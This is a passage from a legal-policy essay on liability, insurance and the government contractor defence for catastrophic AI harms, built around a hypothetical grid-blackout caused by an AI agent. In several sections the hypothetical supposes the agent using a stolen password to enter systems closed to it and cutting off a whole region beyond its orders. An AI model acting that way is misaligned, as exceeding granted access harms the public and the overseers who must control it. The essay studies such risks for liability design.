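Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the available insurance didn't reassure private companies, because claims could exceed everything they owned. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers at first provided $60 million per accident, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by the reactor operators.

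The money now comes in two layers. Since January 2024, the operator of a large reactor has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators then pay a retrospective premium of about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. No more than about $25 million of it is due in any one year. With roughly 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

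That sum is also the cap on liability. If claims exceed it, the act commits Congress to review the accident and consider further compensation, but it does not guarantee any particular amount. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

The act also channels liability to the operator. The operator's cover pays for anyone legally responsible, including the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which company's insurance to pursue. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must also give up most of their defences, including that they were not at fault, which in effect makes them strictly liable. The commission declined to make that declaration after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the best-known American reactor accident. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims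 and legal costs.

Under the act, the Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run the government's nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, instead of making them join the operators' pool. It pays for their public liability in a nuclear accident up to a limit, which Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and inflation adjustments have since raised above $16 billion. The indemnity applies even if a contractor was grossly negligent. Since 1988 the department has been required to offer the indemnity, and Congress has balanced it with fines for breaking nuclear safety rules, originally up to $100,000 a day for each violation.

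None of this covers harm from AI, but it shows what a full indemnity would do in the version of the blackout where intelligence agency A runs the agent. The victims would have someone able to pay their damages up to the ceiling, and D would pay none. Only the fines and the fear of losing the contract would give D a reason to spend $20 million on the precaution. At the original rate, a violation that lasted all year could bring $36.5 million in fines, so the precaution would be worthwhile if inspectors had more than about a 55% chance of catching D.

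### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models should have strict, limited and exclusive liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences. They would pay regardless of fault, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. They would also have to carry insurance.

He argues partly that the most successful developers in a technology race are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium replaces a vague future loss with a definite bill today. Exclusive liability saves on litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy instead of several. The drawback, as with the ARCH Act, is that U has no reason to take its $7 million precaution.

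The cap is the most disputed part. Kierans and colleagues point out that the nuclear cap limits what companies pay but not the harm an accident can do. A cap can also work as a subsidy. Under strict liability, D expects to pay $30 million a year if it doesn't take its precaution. A $16 billion cap would reduce that to $16 million, while the total expected loss would stay at $60 million. The cap would even make the negligence rule ineffective, because D would no longer spend $20 million on the precaution to avoid $16 million in expected liability.

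Trout replies that insolvency already caps liability. In his view, victims are better off with mandatory insurance and a legal cap well above what developers can pay than with unlimited liability for damages no one can collect. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would do little for safety.

The table compares several versions under strict liability, assuming that insurers charge exactly the loss they expect and that, except in the third row, the premium reflects D's precaution. In the pool, D and four other developers each pay up to $3.1 billion after an accident at any one of them, on top of $500 million of insurance. The table leaves out D's payments for accidents at other developers, since D's precaution doesn't affect those payments.

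| Arrangement | D's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | D's choice | Available to the victims from D, insurers and the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's own assets only | $30 million | $35 million | Skip it | $30 billion |
| $20 billion of extra insurance | $50 million | $45 million | Take it | $50 billion |
| $20 billion of extra insurance at a flat premium of $20 million | $50 million | $55 million | Skip it | $50 billion |
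| Cap of $16 billion | $16 million | $28 million | Skip it | $16 billion |
| Cap of $16 billion, lost if D skips the precaution | $30 million | $28 million | Take it | $16 billion |
| Pool of five developers, cap of $16 billion | $3.6 million | $21.8 million | Skip it | $16 billion |

Trout's argument holds if the cap is high. With the insurance in the second row, liability capped at $50 billion makes D act and gives the victims $20 billion more than they would get under uncapped liability without insurance. A cap at the nuclear level has neither effect.

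The pool gives D the weakest financial incentive because the other developers pay most of the bill, though this also gives them a reason to watch D closely. Nuclear operators also work under a regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut one down, so the safety of American reactors is not evidence that pooled liability would be enough by itself.

A cap can work better if developers have to earn it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, and that the cap would give developers a reason to take part. In the fifth row, D takes its precaution because skipping it would expose all $30 billion of its assets. But the cap also means victims can collect $14 billion less from D than they otherwise could, and the arrangement depends on the certifier noticing if D stops taking the precaution.

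Victims bear any loss above the cap unless the state pays. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues from the history of nuclear accidents that only governments can reliably pay in full once claims exceed what the private sector can cover. It also warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Trout proposes that the government provide the cover private insurers can't, and charge premiums based on risk. For the last $10 billion of the blackout, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, or $5 million if D took its precaution. A free guarantee would pay the victims just as much but give D no reason to take care.

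### What insurers cover now

Very few insurance policies mention AI explicitly, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A technology company's errors and omissions policy might pay if its carelessly built AI agent put a bug in a customer's software. General liability insurance might pay if the agent was part of a physical product that injured someone. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025, such as those from false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

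Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A business's renewed policy may therefore exclude a loss that its old one might have covered.

The exclusions for catastrophes are older and broader. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would probably rule out coverage for the blackout. Even without it, a policy's limit for a single claim would be tiny compared with $60 billion.

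New cover on that scale would be hard to find. Trout estimates that a company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially, spread over several policies. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, and he expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. At 6%, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion a year, which is 60 times the fair premium in the blackout example. Insurers cannot know that the probability is 1 in 1,000, so they charge extra for that uncertainty.

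Trout also asks whether a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt today's developers. It would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many startups would fail, and was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. His figures are already out of date. OpenAI hoped to raise more than $20 billion in a single round, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026). However, investors may be less willing to fund a developer after a disaster, when it would need the money most.

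Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay damages is not the main distortion that insurance could correct. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The race for customers and the founders' overconfidence seem to him at least as important. But $20 billion is the most the insurance market could cover, and a disaster could cause more damage than that. His result shows that insurance can do little about a large developer's inability to pay, and leaves open how much that inability would matter in a $60 billion disaster.

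### When insurers make accidents less likely

Insurance can still help if the insurer acts as a private regulator. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators' liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on what its inspectors find. Operators also insure some of their own losses through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) that requires them to join the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

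Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, finds that this kind of success depends on a few conditions. Insurers work hardest at prevention when they have a few large customers and could lose a lot from one accident. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals do best, because their customers keep the savings from preventing losses. A single insurer may also spend more on safety research than competing insurers would, because no competitor can copy the results and undercut its price. The evidence on pollution insurance fits this pattern. The insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution.

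Insurers do badly when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or when criminals adapt to their targets' precautions. An insurer that covered D would probably do more to prevent the malfunction than to stop the extortionist. Insurers can also cut their costs by making customers harder to sue instead of safer. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information after an attack. Clear strict liability gives insurers less opportunity to do this. Under negligence, a single insurer might even prefer low safety standards across the industry, because courts judge its customers against those standards.

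He therefore opposes a broad insurance mandate with low coverage limits, which the largest companies would meet through captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent). He would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for a short list of catastrophes. Their coverage limits would be $2 billion or more, and they couldn't use captives. If the developers didn't form a mutual insurer, the state could force insurers into a joint pool.

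For D, $2 billion of extra cover would raise the yearly saving from the precaution from $15 million to only $16 million. The precaution costs $20 million, so the premium alone would not change D's decision. Trout's mandate would have to work through inspections and conditions. For example, insurers could refuse cover until D took the precaution, as they already do when they make cyber cover conditional on stronger login security. It is uncertain whether they could judge a frontier model as well as a login system, because most of the relevant experts work for the developers. Trout hopes that a mutual could borrow these experts, but D's own engineers and competitors would then risk setting the standard D has to meet.

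In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) told a California working group on frontier models that insurance complements clear tort liability but does not replace it. They consider it risky to give companies safe harbours from ordinary tort claims while the dangers are uncertain and no one has found robust safeguards. Trout's analysis gives some support to their point about insurance, since he accepts that insurers' influence depends on what their customers are liable for. If SB 3444 freed D from liability for the blackout, a liability insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the agent. Their objection to safe harbours is the stronger argument against Trout's cap, at least if the cap is lower than what developers could pay.

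### Penalties for near misses

Another way round the judgment-proof problem is to penalise a developer for events it can afford to pay for. Trout's definition of a Critical AI Occurrence includes events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Weil's punitive damages would also make developers pay before a catastrophe, but only if there is a victim who can sue. A statute could impose a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

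Suppose the agent comes close to causing a blackout once in 100 years on average, and D's precaution halves that rate too. Under strict liability alone, the precaution costs D $20 million a year and saves it only $15 million, so D doesn't take it. Adding a penalty of $1 billion per near miss would raise the savings by $5 million a year, so D would break even. With a $2 billion penalty, D's expected yearly cost is $50 million without the precaution and $45 million with it, so D takes the precaution. D also has enough money to pay a penalty of that size.

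U has too little money for even this to work. If its precaution cut near misses by a fifth, the penalty would have to be $3.2 billion to change its decision, and U has only $3 billion. It would be simpler to order U to have an engineer approve large shutdowns and to send inspectors to check that it does.

Near-miss penalties also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. A developer facing a $2 billion penalty for a near miss would save a large sum by hiding it, since New York and Illinois cap the penalty for not reporting an incident at $3 million. A legislature that adopted near-miss penalties would have to set a higher penalty for concealing a near miss than for the near miss itself, and give someone outside the company access to the logs.

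## What already protects military and intelligence users and their suppliers

When intelligence agency A runs the agent, insurance and minimum capital are unnecessary because the US Treasury could pay the whole $60 billion. But the victims will have difficulty getting A into court. If they fail, they will turn to developer D, which may claim some of the government's protection. No reported decision applies that protection to a frontier model, so the relevant law comes from cases about helicopters, river dikes and a naval air-defence system.

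### Suing the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligent or wrongful conduct of its employees, to the extent that a private person would be liable under local law. A judge hears the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. The act doesn't cover strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a claim for damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft because the property owners had not shown negligence. So even if a state made every deployer strictly liable for AI catastrophes, the victims of the blackout would still have to prove that A's staff had been negligent.

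They would also have to identify a careless government employee, such as the official who connected the AI agent to the power network. The agent itself is not a government employee, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress excluded contractors from the act's definition of a federal agency.

Several exceptions restore the government's immunity, and the broadest covers discretionary functions. Courts apply it when an employee had a choice of the kind that involves public policy, such as trading safety against cost, even if the employee chose badly. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court applied the exception after fertiliser from a federal export programme exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated a decision about whether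 to warn thousands of military and civilian personnel of a possible danger as a choice involving public policy.

If A's officials let the agent act without human approval because they thought a person would react too slowly to an intrusion, the exception would probably protect that decision as a trade-off between speed and safety. But if A's own binding rules required an officer to approve any command that cuts off a district, and the officer on duty disabled that step, the exception would not apply because the rules left the officer no choice, and the suit could go ahead. The exception therefore gives an agency a reason to keep its AI rules vague, much as SB 3444 gives a developer a reason to promise little in its safety protocol.

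Another exception covers combatant activities of the armed forces or the Coast Guard "during time of war". The Ninth Circuit (1992), the appeals court for the western states, held that this doesn't require a declaration of war, only that the executive branch deliberately engages another nation's forces in organised hostilities on a significant scale. The activity doesn't have to be violent if it is necessary to the fighting and directly connected with it, so using a model to plan ammunition deliveries to the front would probably qualify. A peacetime blackout at home probably would not, especially if A is a civilian agency.

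The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The digest *Federal Tort Claims Act* describes a case in which a State Department officer posted to Haiti and her husband sued over the faulty design and construction of their government housing. The trial court held that it had no jurisdiction. The exception depends on where the injury occurs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied it even though officials had planned the harmful act in the United States. If A ran the agent from Virginia and it blacked out a region of another country, the victims could not sue the United States under the act.

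### Soldiers and secrets

Members of the armed forces face a further obstacle. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries that service members suffer in the course of their service. In one of the claims it rejected, a soldier's estate blamed an unsafe heating system for the barracks fire that killed him. If a soldier froze to death in his barracks during the blackout, his family could not sue A. The family of a soldier who froze at his parents' house while on leave might be able to, because in *Brooks v. United States* (1949) the Court had allowed a suit after an army truck hit soldiers on leave.

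The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to give an accident report to the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a bomber testing secret equipment. The privilege can also end a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft that the Navy had cancelled, the Court held that judges may not try claims if doing so would disclose state secrets, and may not award relief to either side.

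This could matter more for AI than for most equipment. To prove what the agent did, the victims would need its logs, A's instructions to it and A's test results, which are probably the records A most wants to protect. The privilege would also hamper a suit against D. Courts have dismissed suits against private companies that could not present a valid defence without secret evidence, so D might benefit from A's secrecy even if none of the contractor defences covered it. But the government doesn't use the privilege automatically, and the Supreme Court has called it "the option of last resort".

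| Rule | What it takes away | A's blackout at home, in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary function | Claims about policy choices | Applies unless A's staff broke a binding rule |
| Combatant activities | Claims arising from fighting in time of war | Probably doesn't apply |
| Foreign country | Claims for injuries abroad | Doesn't apply |
| *Feres* | Claims by service members hurt in the course of service | Bars those claims only |
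| State secrets | Evidence, and sometimes the whole case | Depends on what A has to reveal |

Other countries set different limits on military liability. In Britain, the common-law doctrine of combat immunity means that soldiers owe no duty of care during combat. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it automatically to decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. A careless decision in London to buy an untested model would therefore be easier to challenge than a commander's decision to trust the model under fire. German law has been more protective of military operations abroad. In 2009 a German colonel called in an airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing many civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that the country's law on state liability does not apply to armed missions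 abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duties in any case. The Federal Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020 but questioned the general exclusion of missions abroad.

### The helicopter hatch

Suppliers' main protection is the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). They can't claim sovereign immunity, because it belongs to the state.

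David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off the Virginia coast during a training exercise but drowned when he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so the pressure of the water held it shut. According to *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, by the law professor Bradford Clark, the United States and the officials who had approved the design were immune from suit, so Boyle's father sued the manufacturer. A jury awarded him $725,000.

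By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States of any dangers that it knew about and the United States did not.

The Court reasoned from the exception for discretionary functions. An official who chooses a helicopter design must balance safety against performance and cost. If victims could sue the manufacturer over that choice, a jury would indirectly second-guess the official, and manufacturers would pass the cost of liability on to the government. The first two conditions limit the defence to features that an official considered. The Court added the third because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger for fear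 of losing the contract.

The Court gave two examples of cases where the defence does not apply. If the government orders stock helicopters by model number, it has no particular interest in which way the hatches open, so the manufacturer remains liable for a defective hatch. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet that specification and also include the safety features that state law requires.

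The defence is broad in other respects. It applies to claims by bystanders as well as soldiers, and it covers designs the contractor produced itself, as long as an official approved them. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that this approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who lacked the expertise to see the defect. That danger seems greater for frontier models than for helicopters, because few people outside the developers can judge how a model will behave.

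Makers of components can use the defence too. In the Ninth Circuit's *Getz, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2011), a case about a military helicopter crash in Afghanistan, the defence barred all the state-law claims against Boeing, Honeywell and a maker of engine controls. D could therefore invoke it even if another company had built D's model into the finished system.

### Work that the government ordered

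An older rule protects contractors that carry out the government's instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract. As expected, the diverted river washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority.

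In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* doesn't free a contractor from having to stand trial. Detainees at an immigration centre in Colorado had sued the company that ran it, GEO Group, over rules that made them clean the building without pay. GEO argued that *Yearsley* gave it the government's own immunity, so it should be able to appeal as soon as the trial judge rejected that argument. The Court disagreed because *Yearsley* is a defence on the merits, which a contractor uses to show that it acted lawfully.

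Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) suggests that the ruling's reasoning may apply to other contractor defences. The Ninth Circuit had already taken that view of the *Boyle* defence when, Courthouse News reports, it refused to hear General Dynamics' early appeal in a case about a mortar cartridge that exploded too soon and killed a soldier. A good defence may therefore not spare D years of litigation, during which the victims could demand its internal safety tests.

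### The Aegis system and Iran Air 655

The closest precedent for an AI disaster involves a computerised weapon. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In *Koohi v. United States* (Ninth Circuit, 1992), relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for operating the ship carelessly. They also sued General Electric, RCA and other companies, alleging that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the mistake.

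The government and the companies argued that a military operation was a political question that judges should not decide. The court rejected this, partly because judges can award damages without directing the armed forces. But the families still lost because the exception for combatant activities protected the United States even if the crew had been careless, and regardless of whether its missiles were "smart" or "dumb".

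The exception did not apply directly to the manufacturers, but the Ninth Circuit held that it also displaced the claims against them. The court reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people against whom it directs force in an authorised operation, and that allowing a lawsuit against the weapon's maker would impose that duty.

This protection is much broader than *Boyle*'s, since the court did not ask whether the Navy had specified the feature at fault or whether the companies had warned of its dangers. The case would greatly help a developer whose model misidentified a target in combat, but it would help D less after the blackout, because A had not directed force at anyone in the region.

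Other courts extended the idea from weapons to services. The D.C. Circuit (2009) dismissed claims by Iraqis who alleged that contractors working as interrogators and interpreters had abused them or their relatives at Abu Ghraib prison. Under its test, state law could not apply to a contractor that took part in combatant activities under the military's command. The Fourth Circuit adopted the same test and held that a contractor could keep this protection even after disobeying military instructions.

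### Hencely v. Fluor

The Supreme Court rejected the Fourth Circuit's rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, decided on 22 April 2026. The case arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that provided services on the base. The Army wanted contractors to hire Afghans wherever possible, and it had cleared Nayeb for work although it knew of his past links with the Taliban.

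Fluor was responsible for supervising Nayeb. An Army investigation found that the company had let him borrow tools he didn't need for his work, which he used to build the bomb. The rules required Fluor to escort him off the base after his shift, but it relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee. Nayeb went unnoticed for almost an hour. On Veterans Day 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped Nayeb as he headed to a running race, and Nayeb detonated his explosive vest. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled.

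Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combatant activities. The Supreme Court sent it back, holding that the claims could go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that nothing in the Constitution expressly displaces such a claim, and that the exception for combatant activities protects the government, not its contractors. *Boyle* does protect contractors, but only when the government told them to do what the victim challenges. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave them unsupervised, so Thomas considered the contract more like the air conditioner contract than the helicopter contract.

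He also thought the Fourth Circuit had misunderstood the purpose of the exception, which is to protect the military's decisions in combat. State law conflicts with that purpose only if the conduct can reasonably count as the military's own. The Fourth Circuit had itself concluded that Hencely's claims would not require a court to judge whether the military had acted reasonably.

Fluor and the government argued that the Constitution bars such suits because it gives the power to wage war to Congress and the President. Thomas replied by citing two earlier cases. In 1804 the Court held a navy captain liable for following unlawful orders to seize a Danish ship, and during the Second World War it let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to a company that supplied an army camp. Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it has done for companies involved in testing atomic weapons. The Defense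 Department had also warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from responsibility for their own actions.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought state law should not apply in a war zone. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the Army for clearing Nayeb, so a jury would have to judge military policy. The parties might demand secret documents and question commanders under oath, and the court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. He also pointed out that if the Army and Fluor were both at fault, Fluor might have to pay the Army's share of the damages, since Hencely could not sue the Army.

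The majority has the better argument on the legal texts, and its rule has a practical advantage because a contractor can avoid liability by doing what the military asked. But Alito's prediction about the trial is plausible, because a defendant that can't make the government pay has a strong reason to tell the jury that the government was to blame.

### What the decision leaves open

The Court didn't decide whether Fluor was negligent or whether a state court should apply Afghan law in a case like this. For AI developers, the more important uncertainty is how much of *Koohi* is still good law. The Congressional Research Service considers the D.C. Circuit's and Third Circuit's tests overruled along with the Fourth Circuit's. The Navy itself decided to shoot down the airliner, so *Koohi* fits the new rule in that respect. But the families sued the manufacturers over the design of Aegis. If the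 Navy never considered the feature that misled the crew, it is hard to say that the military itself chose that feature.

It is also unclear what counts as authorisation. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* criticises the new standard as vague and unworkable, because the military relies on contractors for almost everything and does not always tell them how to do it. The firm advises contractors and so has an interest in a broad defence, but it fairly points out that *Boyle* requires the government to approve a design, not necessarily to dictate it. *Hencely* did not overrule *Boyle*, so approval of precise specifications should still count as authorisation.

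Miller & Chevalier adds that contractors can still rely on the state secrets privilege and the political question doctrine. The Ninth Circuit rejected a political question argument in *Koohi*, but other courts might accept one if the victims' case required the court to second-guess a military decision.

*Hencely* concerned state law, so it did not settle whether the contractor defence applies to claims under federal statutes. The Ninth Circuit had earlier applied the defence to claims under a federal statute on deaths at sea. If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act without mentioning the defence, developers could argue that it applied to claims under that Act too, so the drafters should state in the text whether it does.

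### Four ways to supply agency A

The table below shows how D would fare after a peacetime blackout in the United States. In every case, D trained its model carelessly and would owe the victims damages if its customer were an ordinary company. The cases differ only in D's dealings with A. "Settled" means that the legal rule is clear, although no court has applied it to a frontier model.

In the simplest case, A buys access to the same model that D sells to grid companies, which is equivalent to buying the stock helicopter. D has no contractor defence because A chose the model but did not specify how to make it, even if A tested it for months before choosing it. The court in *Hencely* repeated the rule about stock models with approval.

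Next, suppose D fine-tunes the model to A's specification. Whether D has a good defence depends on what A specified. If A required the agent to cut off a district within two seconds of detecting an intrusion, without waiting for a human, and that feature caused the blackout, D probably has one. A considered the danger and decided that speed was worth the risk, and a negligence rule that required D to add an approval step would directly contradict the contract.

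Most specifications for a model are likely to look different. A would ask for a certain score on a set of tests, or for an agent that can manage a network of a given size. It would not specify the model's weights, which are produced by training rather than written by hand. D can meet a performance requirement like these and still take reasonable care, as with the air conditioner's cooling capacity. In the version of the blackout where the agent uses a stolen password to enter systems that were closed to it, D also fails the second condition, because the agent did not do what A specified.

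The case would be harder if D had written a detailed training plan, including the data and the behaviour it would reward, and A's officials had approved it. *Boyle* does not require the government to have written the specifications, so D could argue that its plan was precise enough to count. The victims would reply that the plan described how D would train the model, not how the model would behave. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

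In the third variant, D's own tests have shown that the agent sometimes uses passwords it finds in files, and D hasn't told A. D then loses the *Boyle* defence, however precise the specification was, because it failed to warn A of a danger that D knew about and A did not. The outcome would be much less clear if D had given only a general warning. Developers often publish statements that their models can behave unexpectedly, but A could not learn from such a statement which step to guard. If A had found the same behaviour in its own tests, D would not have had to warn A about it.

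The condition covers only what the developer knew, so a developer with a precise specification is legally safer if it never runs the test. If it runs the test and finds a danger, it may lose the contract by reporting it, and it loses the defence by staying silent. Ramakrishnan describes how ordinary negligence law discourages developers from looking for danger, and the contractor defence strengthens that incentive. The buyer could counter it by making the tests part of the specification.

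Finally, A might buy the model under a contract that permits "any lawful use". Whether D is protected then depends on what the victims accuse it of.

| Variant | Does D have a contractor defence? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | No | Settled |
| Fine-tuned model, and A specified the feature that caused the blackout | Yes, if D gave the required warnings | Likely |
| Fine-tuned model, and A specified only the results | No | Likely |
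| Fine-tuned model, and A approved D's training plan | Perhaps | Open |
| Hidden flaw that D knew of and A did not | No | Settled |
| "Any lawful use", and the victims say D trained the model carelessly | No | Likely |
| "Any lawful use", and the victims say D should have blocked this use | Perhaps | Open |

If a military force had used the model in combat, D could rely on *Koohi* in all of these variants. The outcome would be uncertain in most of them, though concealing a known flaw could hardly count as the military's own decision. Before *Hencely*, the US government accepted a limit on that argument. It told the Supreme Court that every appeals court to consider the matter required a claim to arise out of the military's combatant activities, according to Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case About Preemption*. Under that limit, the argument usually wouldn't cover an intelligence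 agency's peacetime work.

### Whether permission amounts to direction

D's best textual argument rests on the word "authorized". The majority in *Hencely* allowed the suit because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. If A's contract lets it use the model for any lawful purpose, and A chose to run a power network with it, D could argue that A authorised the use that led to the blackout.

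The argument is mistaken because it relies on the wrong kind of permission. In *Yearsley*, the government permitted the contractor to build the dikes, whereas in a contract for any lawful use, the contractor permits the government to use the product. Such a clause covers what A may do with the model, but not how D must train and test it. If D trained the model carelessly, A did not authorise that carelessness merely by obtaining the right to use the model.

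The facts of *Hencely* support this reading. The Army knew that Nayeb had been involved with the Taliban and cleared him anyway, but the Court did not treat that decision as approval of Fluor's poor supervision. Similarly, A's decision to accept a risky model doesn't mean that A chose everything that made it risky.

D's lawyers would emphasise that Fluor had broken express duties in its contract, whereas a contract for any lawful use might impose no duty on D concerning the agent's behaviour. D could then argue that it had done everything A asked. But the air conditioner's manufacturer could argue the same, and the Court thought state law would generally still apply to it. When the government is silent, the contractor usually remains bound by the ordinary duty of care.

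D would have a stronger defense if the victims argued that it should have stopped A from using the model on a power network. The contract forbids D to block lawful uses, so a state-law duty to block this one would contradict the contract, as the duty to fit a different hatch did in *Boyle*. The same reasoning would apply if A had insisted that D remove a particular safeguard. A court might answer that D was free to refuse such terms, though the helicopter manufacturer in *Boyle* was also free to refuse its contract.

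A's instructions to the agent also matter. If an officer orders the agent to shut down a substation and it does, the shutdown is A's own decision, and the victims would struggle to blame D. If the officer tells the agent to keep intruders out and it cuts off the whole region, A has specified the result but not the method. Permitting a model's use, or even giving it a broad order, should therefore not count as directing what it did. A court might still decide otherwise if A had known from its own tests that the agent was likely to respond this way.

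Developers can improve their position before anything goes wrong. Miller & Chevalier advises contractors to collect evidence that the government approved the way they carry out its policies. D could ask A to approve a written account of what the agent will do without human consent and how it has failed in tests. This would help both A and D, provided someone at A understood the account before signing it. The firm also suggests asking the government for indemnity against unusually hazardous risks and refusing work that is too dangerous.

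### The effect on D's precaution

If A is immune and D is not, the victims can claim only against D. In a state with joint and several liability, D could owe all $60 billion even if A was mostly to blame. D could recover a share from A only if A's immunity allowed it. D can pay no more than $30 billion, so the victims bear the rest of the loss, although the Treasury could have covered it.

A contractor defence that might succeed also weakens D's reason to take care. Under a negligence rule, if victims can always prove a breach, a careless D expects to pay $30 million a year. If D expects the defence to succeed in more than one case in three, its expected payment falls below the $20 million cost of its precaution. It then saves money by skipping the precaution, just as it would if the defence were certain to succeed.

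As long as A is immune, damages give it no reason to take its own $7 million precaution. If D is also protected and neither takes its precaution, the yearly cost to society is $15 million higher than if both did.

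## Whether national security uses should be exempt

Existing law protects a military or intelligence agency from most lawsuits and gives the developer that supplies its AI model a partial defence. A legislature that writes a special rule for AI catastrophes has to decide whether to protect either of them further. A user exemption would free the agency that runs the model from liability, and a supplier exemption would free the developer or contractor that provided it. A legislature can adopt one without the other, and some arguments for exempting the developer are also reasons to make the agency pay.

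The table below starts from the rule that worked best when the deployer was a private company, under which D is strictly liable but a careless deployer pays. Its assumptions are that D can pay in full, that A responds to damages as a company would, and that A becomes strictly liable if only D is exempt.

| Who is exempt | Does D act? | Does A act? | Yearly cost to society | Expected yearly loss that victims bear |
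|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes | $45 million | $0 |
| A only | Yes | No | $50 million | $0 |
| D only | No | Yes | $55 million | $0 |
| Both | No | No | $60 million | $60 million |

The assumption about A is doubtful, because damages against the United States usually come from the Treasury, not from the agency's own budget, and an agency has no profits to protect. Suing A is therefore a good way to get the victims paid but may do little to make A careful, so exempting it would mainly hurt the victims. D has only $30 billion for the victims but strong reasons not to lose it, so exempting D would mainly reduce safety.

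### Judging military decisions

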